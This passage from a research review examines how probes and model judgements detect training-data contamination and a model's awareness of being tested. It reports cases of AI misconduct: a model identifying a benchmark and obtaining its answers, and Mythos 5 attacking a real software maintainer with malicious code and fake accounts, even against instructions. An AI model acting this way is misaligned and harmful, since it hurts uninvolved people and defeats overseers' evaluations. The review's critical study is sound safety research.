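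The researchers then trained a classifier on the pattern of brain activity that each face produced. It took a weighted sum of the measurements, so it was in effect a linear probe for brains. It separated studied faces that people recognised from new faces that they rejected with an AUROC of 0.83. But those two groups differ both in whether the person had seen the face and in whether the person thought so. People's mistakes make it possible to pull the two apart:

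| Faces compared | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Studied and called "old", against new and called "new" | Exposure and belief | 0.83 |
| Studied, called "old" or "new" | Belief | 0.75 |
| New, called "old" or "new" | Belief | 0.70 |
| Hesitantly called "old", studied or new | Exposure | 0.59 |
| Hesitantly called "new", studied or new | Exposure | 0.51 |

The classifier was much better at detecting whether people believed they had seen a face than whether they actually had. Some of that gap comes from the choice of faces. People made few confident mistakes, so the last two rows use only hesitant answers, which probably reflect weak memories. When the researchers also restricted the belief comparisons to hesitant answers, the AUROCs fell to 0.67 and 0.66, still higher than the 0.59 and 0.51 in the last two rows.

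In a second experiment, seven other people judged whether each face was male or female, so they had no reason to think about whether they had seen it. The AUROC for distinguishing old faces from new ones was 0.56, not reliably above chance, compared with 0.71 when the same people judged whether faces were old. A classifier trained on either task did no better than chance on the other, so most of what it detected seems to have come from trying to remember.

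Murphy and Rissman (2020) review later studies in *Evidence of memory from brain data*. In one study, participants tried to treat old faces as new and to think of someone each new face resembled, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In another, some people carried out a mock theft, some only planned it, and some read about it. Classifiers could identify who knew the details but not how they had learned them. Brain data does sometimes contain information about the source of a memory, though. When people looked at photographs from cameras they had worn, activity in one brain network better indicated whether they had lived through the event, and activity in another whether they had previewed the photograph the day before.

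### Training a probe

A probe for membership starts with a set of members and a set of non-members. The researcher runs the model on each text and saves the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token. Each text is now a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, **h**. Logistic regression, the commonest method, looks for weights **w** and a constant *b* that make

$$p(\text{member} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

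high for the members and low for the non-members. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that it didn't train on, because with thousands of weights and a few hundred texts it could fit even random labels.

This procedure doesn't specify which difference between the two sets the probe should use. Suppose the activations contain a familiarity signal that differs by 0.2 standard deviations between members and non-members, and an independent signal for how recent the text's subject matter is, which differs by 2 standard deviations. The best probe gives the second signal ten times the weight of the first. Its *d'* is √(0.2² + 2²), or 2.01, which gives an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.921 if there were no familiarity signal.

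The same probe would be nearly useless on members and non-members of the same age, with an AUROC of about 0.506, because it would still put most of its weight on recency, which would now be noise. A probe trained on texts of the same age could reach 0.556 with the same familiarity signal. Poorly matched training sets can therefore make a probe look excellent while preventing it from detecting familiarity.

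A failed probe is also hard to interpret. It shows that no weighted sum of the activations at that layer and token separates the sets well, but the information could be at another layer or token, or in a nonlinear form.

### Directions for known things

The best evidence that models have something like an internal recognition signal concerns their knowledge of people, films, cities and songs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about thousands of these entities, such as a basketball player's birthplace. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

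They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. Across all four entity types, some directions in the middle layers responded almost only to known entities, and others almost only to unknown ones. One direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

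These directions also affect what the model does. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer almost every time, and preventing it from using that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the "unknown" direction also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player, while adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The additions were about twice the size of the activations, and almost any addition that large might disrupt a model, so the team repeated the steering with ten random directions from the same dictionary for comparison.

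Adding the "unknown" direction works partly by reducing the attention that some of the model's components give to an entity's name. These components normally use the name to retrieve facts about the entity. The team found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B, with weaker effects.

This resembles the feeling of knowing who someone is, but it may not be familiarity, because the team defined "known" by what the model could recall, not by what was in its training data. A singer who appears on a million pages counts as known whether or not the model saw any particular one of them, and a singer who appeared once in the data counts as unknown if the model can't recall any facts about them. The team also tested the directions on 283 songs released after the models' training, and the "unknown" directions responded more often, as expected. But the models had not seen those songs and could not recall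 facts about them either, so the result doesn't show whether the directions track exposure or recall. Separating the two would require entities that the model had seen but couldn't recall facts about, the counterpart of the studied faces that people called "new".

A model would know about everything the pencil problem mentions even if the problem had been written after the model was trained, so this knowledge doesn't show that the model has seen the problem before.

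### Probes for seen texts

Several teams have tried to detect whether a model has been exposed to particular texts. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the closest forerunner, a probe by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied verbatim completion). Liu's group fine-tuned a copy of the model on some documents until it had memorised them, trained a probe on the copy's activations, and applied the probe to the original model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.655 for the best earlier method, and 0.603 on a similar collection of scientific abstracts, compared with 0.559.

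In both collections the non-members are newer than the members, so these scores may mostly reflect age. Liu and colleagues also tested the probe on models that Oren's team had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen items came from the same benchmarks. The probe scored 0.540 for items the model had seen once and 0.519 for items it had seen twice. The six other methods scored between 0.461 and 0.530.

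*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how an answer forms across a model's layers. A model's final layer converts activations into probabilities for the next token, and the same conversion works roughly on earlier layers. The team applied it to every layer at the point where the model starts its answer to a maths problem. They kept only the probabilities of the ten digits and recorded how concentrated these were and how they changed between layers. A small neural network then used these measurements to classify each problem as contaminated or not. On contaminated problems, models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers. Across four models with seven or eight billion weights, the AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.982 on the original wording and from 0.918 to 0.960 on paraphrases.

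The labels make these figures hard to interpret. A problem counted as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly, and all such problems came from MATH-500 and the AIME competitions up to 2024. The clean problems came from three other sources, which the team describes as newer than the models. A classifier could therefore have labelled every problem correctly just by identifying its benchmark. A model might also commit early to a digit because the problem is easy, or because such problems usually have whole-number answers.

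A second experiment avoids most of this by using the same problems before and after exposure. The team fine-tuned a model on a set of target problems for 32 passes and left the detector unchanged. In the most heavily fine-tuned version, the detector flagged 45.1% of the problems, up from 2.2%, and the model could complete 78.5% of them exactly, up from 17.8%. The wording of the problems can't explain the rise, because it didn't change. But fine-tuning on competition maths might make a model commit earlier on any maths problem, so to rule this out we would also need the flag rate for similar problems left out of the fine-tuning. The detector also flagged very few problems at the start, when the model could already complete almost a fifth of them, which suggests that the detector had learned something other than whether a model can recite a problem.

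### Matched controls and reading before the answer

Braun tries to design a probe test that avoids these objections. The first rule is to use matched controls, ideally items randomly held out before training. New items written to match the old ones, as GSM1k was for GSM8K, may be nearly as good, and so may a held-out part of the same collection.

To check the matching, Braun trained a blind classifier on simple features of the texts, including short character sequences and the losses an unrelated model assigned to the texts. Its accuracy on WikiMIA was 86%, similar to what Das and colleagues had found. On two parts of the Pile, it distinguished training text from held-out text with 49% to 52% accuracy, which is chance level.

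The second rule is to read the activations before the answer appears in the input. If a researcher feeds in the pencil problem followed by "27" and reads the activations at the end, those activations will probably reflect how well 27 fits the question. A contaminated model does better on the items it was trained on, so a probe could separate those items by detecting that the model gets them right. The probe would then be picking up the high score, which the researcher already knew about and wanted to explain independently. Reading at the last token of the question avoids using the answer itself.

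This rule helps, but it probably doesn't remove the problem. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in a chat model's activations, before it began answering, that partly predicted whether the answer would be correct (AUROC 0.73). A probe at the end of the question could pick up the same signal. That matters less if random assignment has made the two sets equally hard, because exposure would then explain any difference in expected success.

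Braun also found that a probe's accuracy at a single layer is a poor test statistic, since even small differences in wording raise it. The first layer has information only about individual tokens, so recognition of a whole item should show up later. The test therefore asks whether accuracy rises with depth by more than wording can explain:

$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(A_\ell - B_\ell\right) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

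*A* is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ in separating suspect items from controls. *B* is its accuracy in separating two groups of unseen controls that differ in wording. The weights are negative for early layers and positive for late ones. For example, with one early layer weighted −1 and one late layer weighted 1, if *A* rises from 0.52 to 0.56 between them and *B* rises from 0.52 to 0.53, *T* is 0.03. A *p*-value comes from shuffling the "suspect" and "control" labels many times and retraining the probe each time.

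### Fifty copies and no verdict

All four comparisons on the Pile were null. *T* was positive on WikiMIA, but Braun's protocol does not allow a verdict when the sets are so easy to tell apart by their text.

The most informative test used Oren's contaminated models again. Before training a model with 1.4 billion weights, Oren and colleagues had put a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data. They did this with 7 copies in one case and 50 in another. The remaining items are ideal controls, and the text-only classifier was indeed at chance. Braun ran the probe on the full record for each item, about 44 words long, and on the question alone, about 7 words:

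| Copies | Text | *p* as first computed | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| 50 | Question | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

One result looked significant, but it was for 7 copies, and 50 copies should have had a stronger effect. Braun traced it to the baseline *B*, which depends on how the controls are divided. Across eight different divisions, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results Braun was using to judge *T*. Allowing for this variation raised the *p*-value from 0.007 to 0.074, which left no verdict of contamination.

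The probe result does not show that the model had no memory of items it had seen 50 times, because the memory may not be readable at the last token. Oren's order test gave overwhelming evidence of exposure for test sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data of this kind of model. In the Hubble experiments, the loss alone perfectly separated questions seen 64 times from unseen ones. The loss draws on every token in a text. A probe at the last token can use how well the model predicted earlier tokens only if the model carries that information forward, which it has no obvious need to do.

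The statistic can also miss real effects. If familiarity were equally readable at every layer, it would add the same amount to each *A* and cancel out of *T*. In simulations, the test found 80% of effects only once accuracy rose by one or two percentage points between the first layer and the best one, and the later correction makes it less sensitive still. Braun also notes that the result comes from one benchmark and one fairly small model, and leaves open whether language models have a familiarity direction at all. The null result does show that an auditor can't yet rely on this kind of probe, even when contamination is certain and heavy.

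### Tests, or things that look like tests

Probes for test awareness work the same way, with test prompts in one training set and ordinary requests in the other. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Jord Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2025 that such probes worked on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and classified safety benchmarks as tests even though the training data contained none. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the signal grew predictably with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters.

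But benchmark prompts usually have a recognizable format. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova measured how often a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified four kinds of prompt as tests. The first kind was benchmark items from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions. The second was ordinary requests, taken from opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The third was some of these requests after another model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth was opening lines that look like casual chat but come from MuTual, a benchmark about understanding conversations.

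| Probe | Benchmark items | Casual lines from a benchmark | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Re-trained | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark items and ordinary requests, and its *d'* on those is more than 5. When the reformatted requests serve as lures instead, *d'* falls to 0.66. Roediger and McDermott's word lists produced a similar drop. Devbunova also had requests rewritten in formal academic prose without changing their structure. The probe classified almost none of these as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than tone.

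Re-training used all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label. Devbunova takes the results to mean that the probe learned the underlying distinction between testing and ordinary use. But the probe could instead have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts. Every prompt labelled "ordinary" began as a ShareGPT message, every prompt labelled "test" came from one of four benchmarks, and the prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same sources as its training prompts.

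The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. The first line of a conversation, such as a remark about catching a train, gives no hint that anyone is testing a model. A probe that classifies every such line as a test has presumably learned to recognize MuTual's style. Results on prompts from outside the four sources also support this explanation. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse, and the re-trained probe flagged none of them. The standard probe didn't flag any either, which is hard to reconcile with what Nguyen's team reported about safety benchmarks. A fairer experiment would exclude one benchmark and one source of ordinary requests from training, then check whether the probe could tell them apart.

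### A direction that changes what models say

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its probe from much cleaner material. The team used 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except for their framing, for instance "You are talking to a real user" in one and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. Averaging the difference in activations across the pairs gives a direction:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{user}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

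Both prompts in a pair have the same format, so format can't have shaped this direction much. The team then used the direction to separate real user messages from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models (7 to 49 billion weights), its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

This time the confound is in the test sets. The team acknowledges that the MASK prompts and user messages differ in topic, style and length, but argues that this is unlikely to matter much because the training pairs were so well matched. But a direction that distinguishes "AI evaluator" from "real user" may also reflect how technical or conversational a prompt sounds, and that alone would separate MASK from casual messages. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, since a direction for conversational tone would beat them as well. The results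 for one model, Nemotron, give some reason for suspicion. When the team averaged Nemotron's scores over all the tokens in a prompt, the difference between tests and user messages in the middle layers had one sign for GSM8K and TruthfulQA and the opposite sign for MASK, which shouldn't happen if the scores reflect whether a prompt is a test.

The separation was present in Olmo 3 models before any chat training. It became clearer after the first stage of that training and then changed little.

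Do models say more about being tested when the internal signal is stronger? The team had another model rate each response to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it). Across all layers and models, the correlation between the probe's score and this rating never exceeded 0.19. That sounds like almost nothing, but very few responses rated above 0, which limits how high a correlation can go. If a share *p* of responses rates above 0, and we ignore differences among those ratings, the rank correlation is

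$$\rho = (\text{AUROC} - 0.5)\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where the AUROC is for predicting which responses those are. The highest correlation, 0.188, came from Qwen3-32B, where 5.3% of responses rated above 0. A perfect predictor would have reached only 0.39 there, and 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74. For Nemotron, where the share was 0.17%, even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation of 0.07.

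The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence than the size of the correlation. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well as the probe. In Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached 0.134. The team took the best of several random directions, which made a high score by luck more likely, so a moderate link in that model remains possible. The ratings are also noisy. Many responses rated 1 contain remarks such as "The user might be testing consistency here", in a scenario where a journalist or customer has asked the model to confirm something. These remarks could be about the character in the scenario rather than a benchmark.

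Steering still had a clear effect. When the team pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the average rating rose in three of them, by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one. Results for the fourth, Qwen3-32B, were irregular, and strong steering sometimes made it produce no output. Pushing the other way had no consistent effect, probably because the ratings were already close to 0.

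So the direction can influence what a model says about tests, even though it barely predicts when the model will say it. Both can be true because the direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, and adding a large amount of it may activate the concept of an evaluator on any prompt. That doesn't show that the same signal causes the few remarks models make without steering. The added vectors were as large as the average activation, and the team used random directions as controls for the probe's accuracy and its correlation with the ratings, but not for the steering. Ferrando and colleagues included that control, so their causal claim is stronger.

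### One confound and two missing controls

Membership probes and test-awareness probes can both succeed by detecting where a text came from. The usual cue is the text's age or benchmark for membership probes, and its layout or dataset for test-awareness probes.

Membership research now checks for this with text-only classifiers, and Braun's use of Oren's models adds random assignment. It still lacks an intervention, because nobody has yet found a direction for "seen in training" and shown that adding it makes a model treat a new item as an old one, or that removing it lowers scores on leaked items. Research on test awareness has interventions but lacks the text-only check. Neither Devbunova nor *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports how well a text-only classifier would separate their test prompts from their ordinary ones.

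The text-only check would mean something different for test-awareness probes, however. Training changes a model's weights, so a model could in principle distinguish a seen item from an unseen one even when the wording doesn't reveal which is which. The model has no such record of why someone sent a prompt. If an evaluator and a parent each send the same pencil problem, with nothing else in the prompt, the activations will be identical, so no probe could tell them apart. Perfectly matched text is therefore ideal for a membership test but would guarantee that a test-awareness probe fails.

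It would therefore be useful to know which cues in the prompt the test-awareness signal depends on, and whether it survives when they change. Researchers could vary format, framing and source independently, as Devbunova began to do, and try the probe on sources it was not trained on. They can also plant test awareness in a model, much as others plant benchmark items. Tim Hua and colleagues, whose prompt pairs supplied the direction above, trained a model to behave differently when it detects a test, and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they had trained the behaviour in, they knew what to look for, which researchers rarely do with a commercial model.

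## When models judge that they are being tested

A probe may find test awareness in activations that never affect what a model says or does. Researchers can instead study the model's own judgements, usually by giving it a transcript and asking whether the conversation came from a test or from ordinary use. This works like an old/new recognition test. Test transcripts take the place of studied items, ordinary transcripts are the lures, and calling an ordinary conversation a test is a false alarm.

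Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine frontier models on them. The best AUROC was 0.83, or a *d'* of about 1.3 assuming equal variances. On transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, the best was 0.95, or a *d'* of 2.3.

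On the chat transcripts alone, Needham's human annotators had an AUROC of 0.819, a little above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.789) and GPT-4.1 (0.760). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the same human score, but it isn't directly comparable with the best model's 0.83, which also covers the agent transcripts, where models did better.

### Twelve judges

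*EvalDetectBench* introduces a newer collection of transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and has 12 models judge them. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score, called P(eval), is the share of answers that amount to "test". Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another, so *EvalDetectBench* uses a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of questions for each judge.

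AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives a *d'* between 1.0 and 1.7. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's newest models each beat the same company's older ones. (Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison is also its smallest, so age isn't the only difference.)

The judges were asked about the user's purpose, but their answers depended partly on how the assistant wrote. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions with various models as the assistant. Average P(eval) was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for those with GPT models and 0.60 for those with Gemini models, and the ordering was similar whichever model was judging. The team then cut each session down to the user's first message and the assistant's reply, and compared this with a version in which the judge wrote its own reply. For GPT-5.4's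 sessions, P(eval) fell from 0.72 to 0.41 when the judge's reply replaced the original. The same change moved the Claude sessions from the least test-like group to the most test-like.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from a set of software bugs and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. When asked whether the likely motive was to get something done or to measure the model's performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or a production setting, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. One GDPval task asked for a spreadsheet and added that someone would grade the final message. Claude and Gemini treated this as decisive evidence of a test, whereas GPT-5.4 reasoned that real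 work gets reviewed too.

An AUROC also depends on how closely the two sets of transcripts resemble each other. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built test runs that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. In a later study, which included Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that every model could reliably identify the test scenarios when asked. The later models may have been better at recognizing tests, or the later scenarios may have been less realistic. To separate these explanations, we'd need the same models' scores on both studies' scenarios.

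### Open models and the effect of format

Nayan and colleagues gave 500 of Needham's chat transcripts to 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Twenty-four beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, equivalent to a *d'* of 0.8. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before they answered made no reliable difference.

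Instruction tuning may help simply by teaching models to answer the question. A model that has only learned to continue text may not do this, so it would score badly even if it represented the difference between tests and real use. The result is good evidence that tuned models are better at reporting this difference, but weaker evidence that they are better at detecting it.

The team then tried Devbunova's prompts, in which some real requests have the format of a benchmark and some benchmark items look like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models were right about more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format and almost none of the real requests in that format, as we would expect if they judged by format alone. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, so more often than not it rated real requests as more test-like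 than tests.

These prompts may be too hard to be a fair test, however, because the casual opening lines from MuTual contain no sign of a test. A model could score at chance on these prompts and still detect the cues in real safety tests.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models, including the two AUROCs and the accuracy of a linear probe. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. The score on chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with the score on Devbunova's prompts and at −0.11 with the probe's accuracy. The team concludes that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things.

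That may be right, but the numbers allow for a stronger connection than they seem to. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.34 to reach significance, and noise shrinks correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\, r_y}$$

Here *r* is a measure's reliability, the correlation between two attempts at the same measurement. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, and the team would have missed it. Scores that cluster near chance, as many did on Devbunova's prompts, tend to have low reliability. The data are evidence against a single trait that every method measures well, but they don't establish how many traits there are.

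The one strong correlation, −0.79, was between a model's score on the chat transcripts and how much the framing of a harmful request affected its compliance. Models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by framing. But the effects of the individual framings cast doubt on a link between awareness and behaviour. Telling models that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18% to 12%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13%. If models had complied less because they believed they were in a test, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both just made the request sound more serious.

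### Better at spotting tests, or readier to say "test"

When a model starts to say "test" more often, we can't tell from its hit rate alone whether it has become better at distinguishing tests from real use or just has a laxer criterion.

Nayan and colleagues' experiments include a clear example of a criterion shift. They gave models 400 questions, half from test settings and half from real use, then repeated the questions with a sentence in front of each saying that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation. The sentence was the same every time, so it gave no information about which questions came from tests. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose by 47 points on the test questions and fell by about 52 on the others. Its overall accuracy fell by only two points, but its rate of "test" answers rose by 49 points. A researcher who had used only test questions would have reported a large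 rise in evaluation awareness.

The AUROC avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on the criterion. *EvalDetectBench* relies on it because asking about evaluation could itself make a judge more suspicious. But the AUROC can still change if the question raises suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate answers, however. Gemma 3 1B had the highest AUROC on Devbunova's prompts, 0.622, which means it ranked them better than chance. But the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 was in the wrong place for its scores, so it classified only 41.7% of the prompts correctly.

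Even a good judge with a reasonable criterion is usually wrong about tests if tests are rare. Take a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which makes it about as sensitive as the best judge in *EvalDetectBench*. Suppose that 1% of the prompts it receives are tests:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Judged to be a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100 | 80 |
| Real use | 9,900 | 1,980 |

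Of the 2,060 prompts that the model judges to be tests, 80 are tests, so these judgements are right about 4% of the time. They would be right 80% of the time in an experiment where half of the transcripts came from tests. For even half of them to be right at the lower base rate, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.8% without lowering its hit rate.

If the same judge used the criterion that minimises mistakes, it would catch only about three of the 100 tests and wrongly flag about two of the 9,900 real prompts. A model that seldom mentions tests may therefore be poor at recognising them, or it may have learned that they are rare.

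### Rates on tests and in real use

Developers often report how frequently a new model shows signs of test awareness, usually in the system card published with its release. *EvalDetectBench* cites several such figures. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming, compared with fewer than 1% for models without a reasoning stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, which privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios about topics such as resisting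 shutdown.

All of these are hit rates, since every transcript came from a test. A rise from 20% to 80% is a change of 1.68 standard deviations, which could come entirely from greater sensitivity or entirely from a looser criterion. If training had only made Sonnet 4.5 more suspicious, its false alarms with ordinary users would also have risen, but false alarms can't be measured from tests alone.

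Figures for real use are much rarer. OpenAI published one in September 2026, in an addendum to a system card that covers GPT-6.1 Sol. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness in OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. The figure is based on unsolicited remarks made during real work. The rate is low, but if it applied to each session, a service with a million sessions a day would produce 7,600 false alarms daily.

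When researchers ask directly, false alarms are far more common. In *EvalDetectBench*, judges gave real coding sessions an average P(eval) of 0.41 to 0.60, which means they were wrong about half the time. Because all of these sessions were real, any difference between judges was a difference in false alarms. The choice of judge model accounted for 27% of the variance in the scores, more than twice as much as the choice of model that wrote the replies. Some models were evidently much more likely than others to call a real session a test, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the criterion without their hit rates on comparable tests.

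The gap between 0.76% and roughly 50% is about 2.4 standard deviations. Differences in models and sessions may explain some of it, but asking the question probably explains a lot, because it suggests the possibility of a test to a model that might never have raised it.

A strict criterion can make a model's remarks about being tested more accurate. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 29% of tests and 0.76% of real sessions. These figures come from different companies' models, so the example is only an illustration. If 1% of the model's sessions were tests, about 28% of its remarks would be correct, compared with 4% for the judge in the table. But it would not mention being tested in 71% of tests.

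### The item, the benchmark or the style

A model could conclude that it's being tested because it recognises the item from its training data, which is evidence of contamination. It could also reach that conclusion in two ways that aren't evidence of contamination. It could recognise a particular benchmark without having seen the item, much as a teacher can tell which exam board set an unfamiliar question, or it could infer from the style of the prompt that this is a test of some kind, without knowing which.

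For most of the transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*, a correct judgement could rest on any of these, because the transcripts come from well-known benchmarks that the judges may have seen in training. The exception is a group of conversations generated for the study with Petri, a tool that has one model play the user and try to elicit bad behaviour from another. No judge could have trained on these conversations, yet P(eval), averaged over each judge's questions, was still 0.97 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. Models can evidently identify tests without remembering the item. They might have recognised the general style of Petri's conversations, or the scenarios might just have seemed contrived.

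Given the pencil problem, a model might recall the exact wording, recognise it as the sort of problem in GSM8K, or notice only that it reads like an exam question. Any of these could lead the model to write "this looks like a benchmark question", so the remark would be poor evidence that the problem had leaked.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp

Anthropic's report *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation before it identified which one. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After ordinary searching, the model began adding phrases such as "puzzle question" and then "AI benchmark question" to its searches. It considered GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and The Decoder reports that it ruled GAIA out after checking 122 of its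 questions. It then went through other benchmarks it could name, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers.

So the model first inferred from the question's style that it was being tested. It then drew up a list of candidates from the benchmarks it knew by name and searched to find the correct one. It doesn't seem to have recognised the item at any stage, since it would have had no reason to look through GAIA if it had remembered the question as part of BrowseComp. The item leaked during the test rather than in training, so the case falls outside contamination as defined at the start.

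The model rarely inferred that it was being tested. *Eval Awareness in Web-Enabled Benchmarks* describes 11 problems that Anthropic flagged in a multi-agent run. In nine, the model came across an answer that was already on the public web, and in the other two it first inferred that it was being tested. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still got eight right, so its score fell by only three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

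Anthropic was looking for leaked answers, so the two cases don't show how often the model suspected a test. It may have had the same suspicion on many other questions and searched normally. The false-alarm rate is also unknown. People do ask obscure questions with many conditions, for quizzes or out of curiosity, and neither case shows whether the model would have started looking for a benchmark if one of these people had sent the question.

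### Real people mistaken for part of a test

Mistaking a real situation for a test can do more harm than failing to recognise a test. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

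Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test but wrong about what belonged to the test, which makes its mistake more like a source error than a simple false alarm. The model was drawing conclusions from details of the situation, not recognising an item or a benchmark.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode without internet access, using a simulator to produce the results of the model's actions. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work, which it relies on when a task outgrows its context, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the maintainer or let it carry on with the task. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was left to carry on, it continued the attack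 in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is a problem for using transcript classification to measure awareness. *EvalDetectBench* treats a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what it would recognise unprompted, and the replays are consistent with that. But Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked and then act as if the opposite were true, so its answer did not predict its behaviour. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answer and behaviour to some degree, though for some of them it nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real rather than whether an attack would cause harm.

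The team also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when it answered that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many real developers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the odds. A worse reason, given in 12% of responses, was that dates in 2026 were a sign of an artificial environment, although it was 2026.

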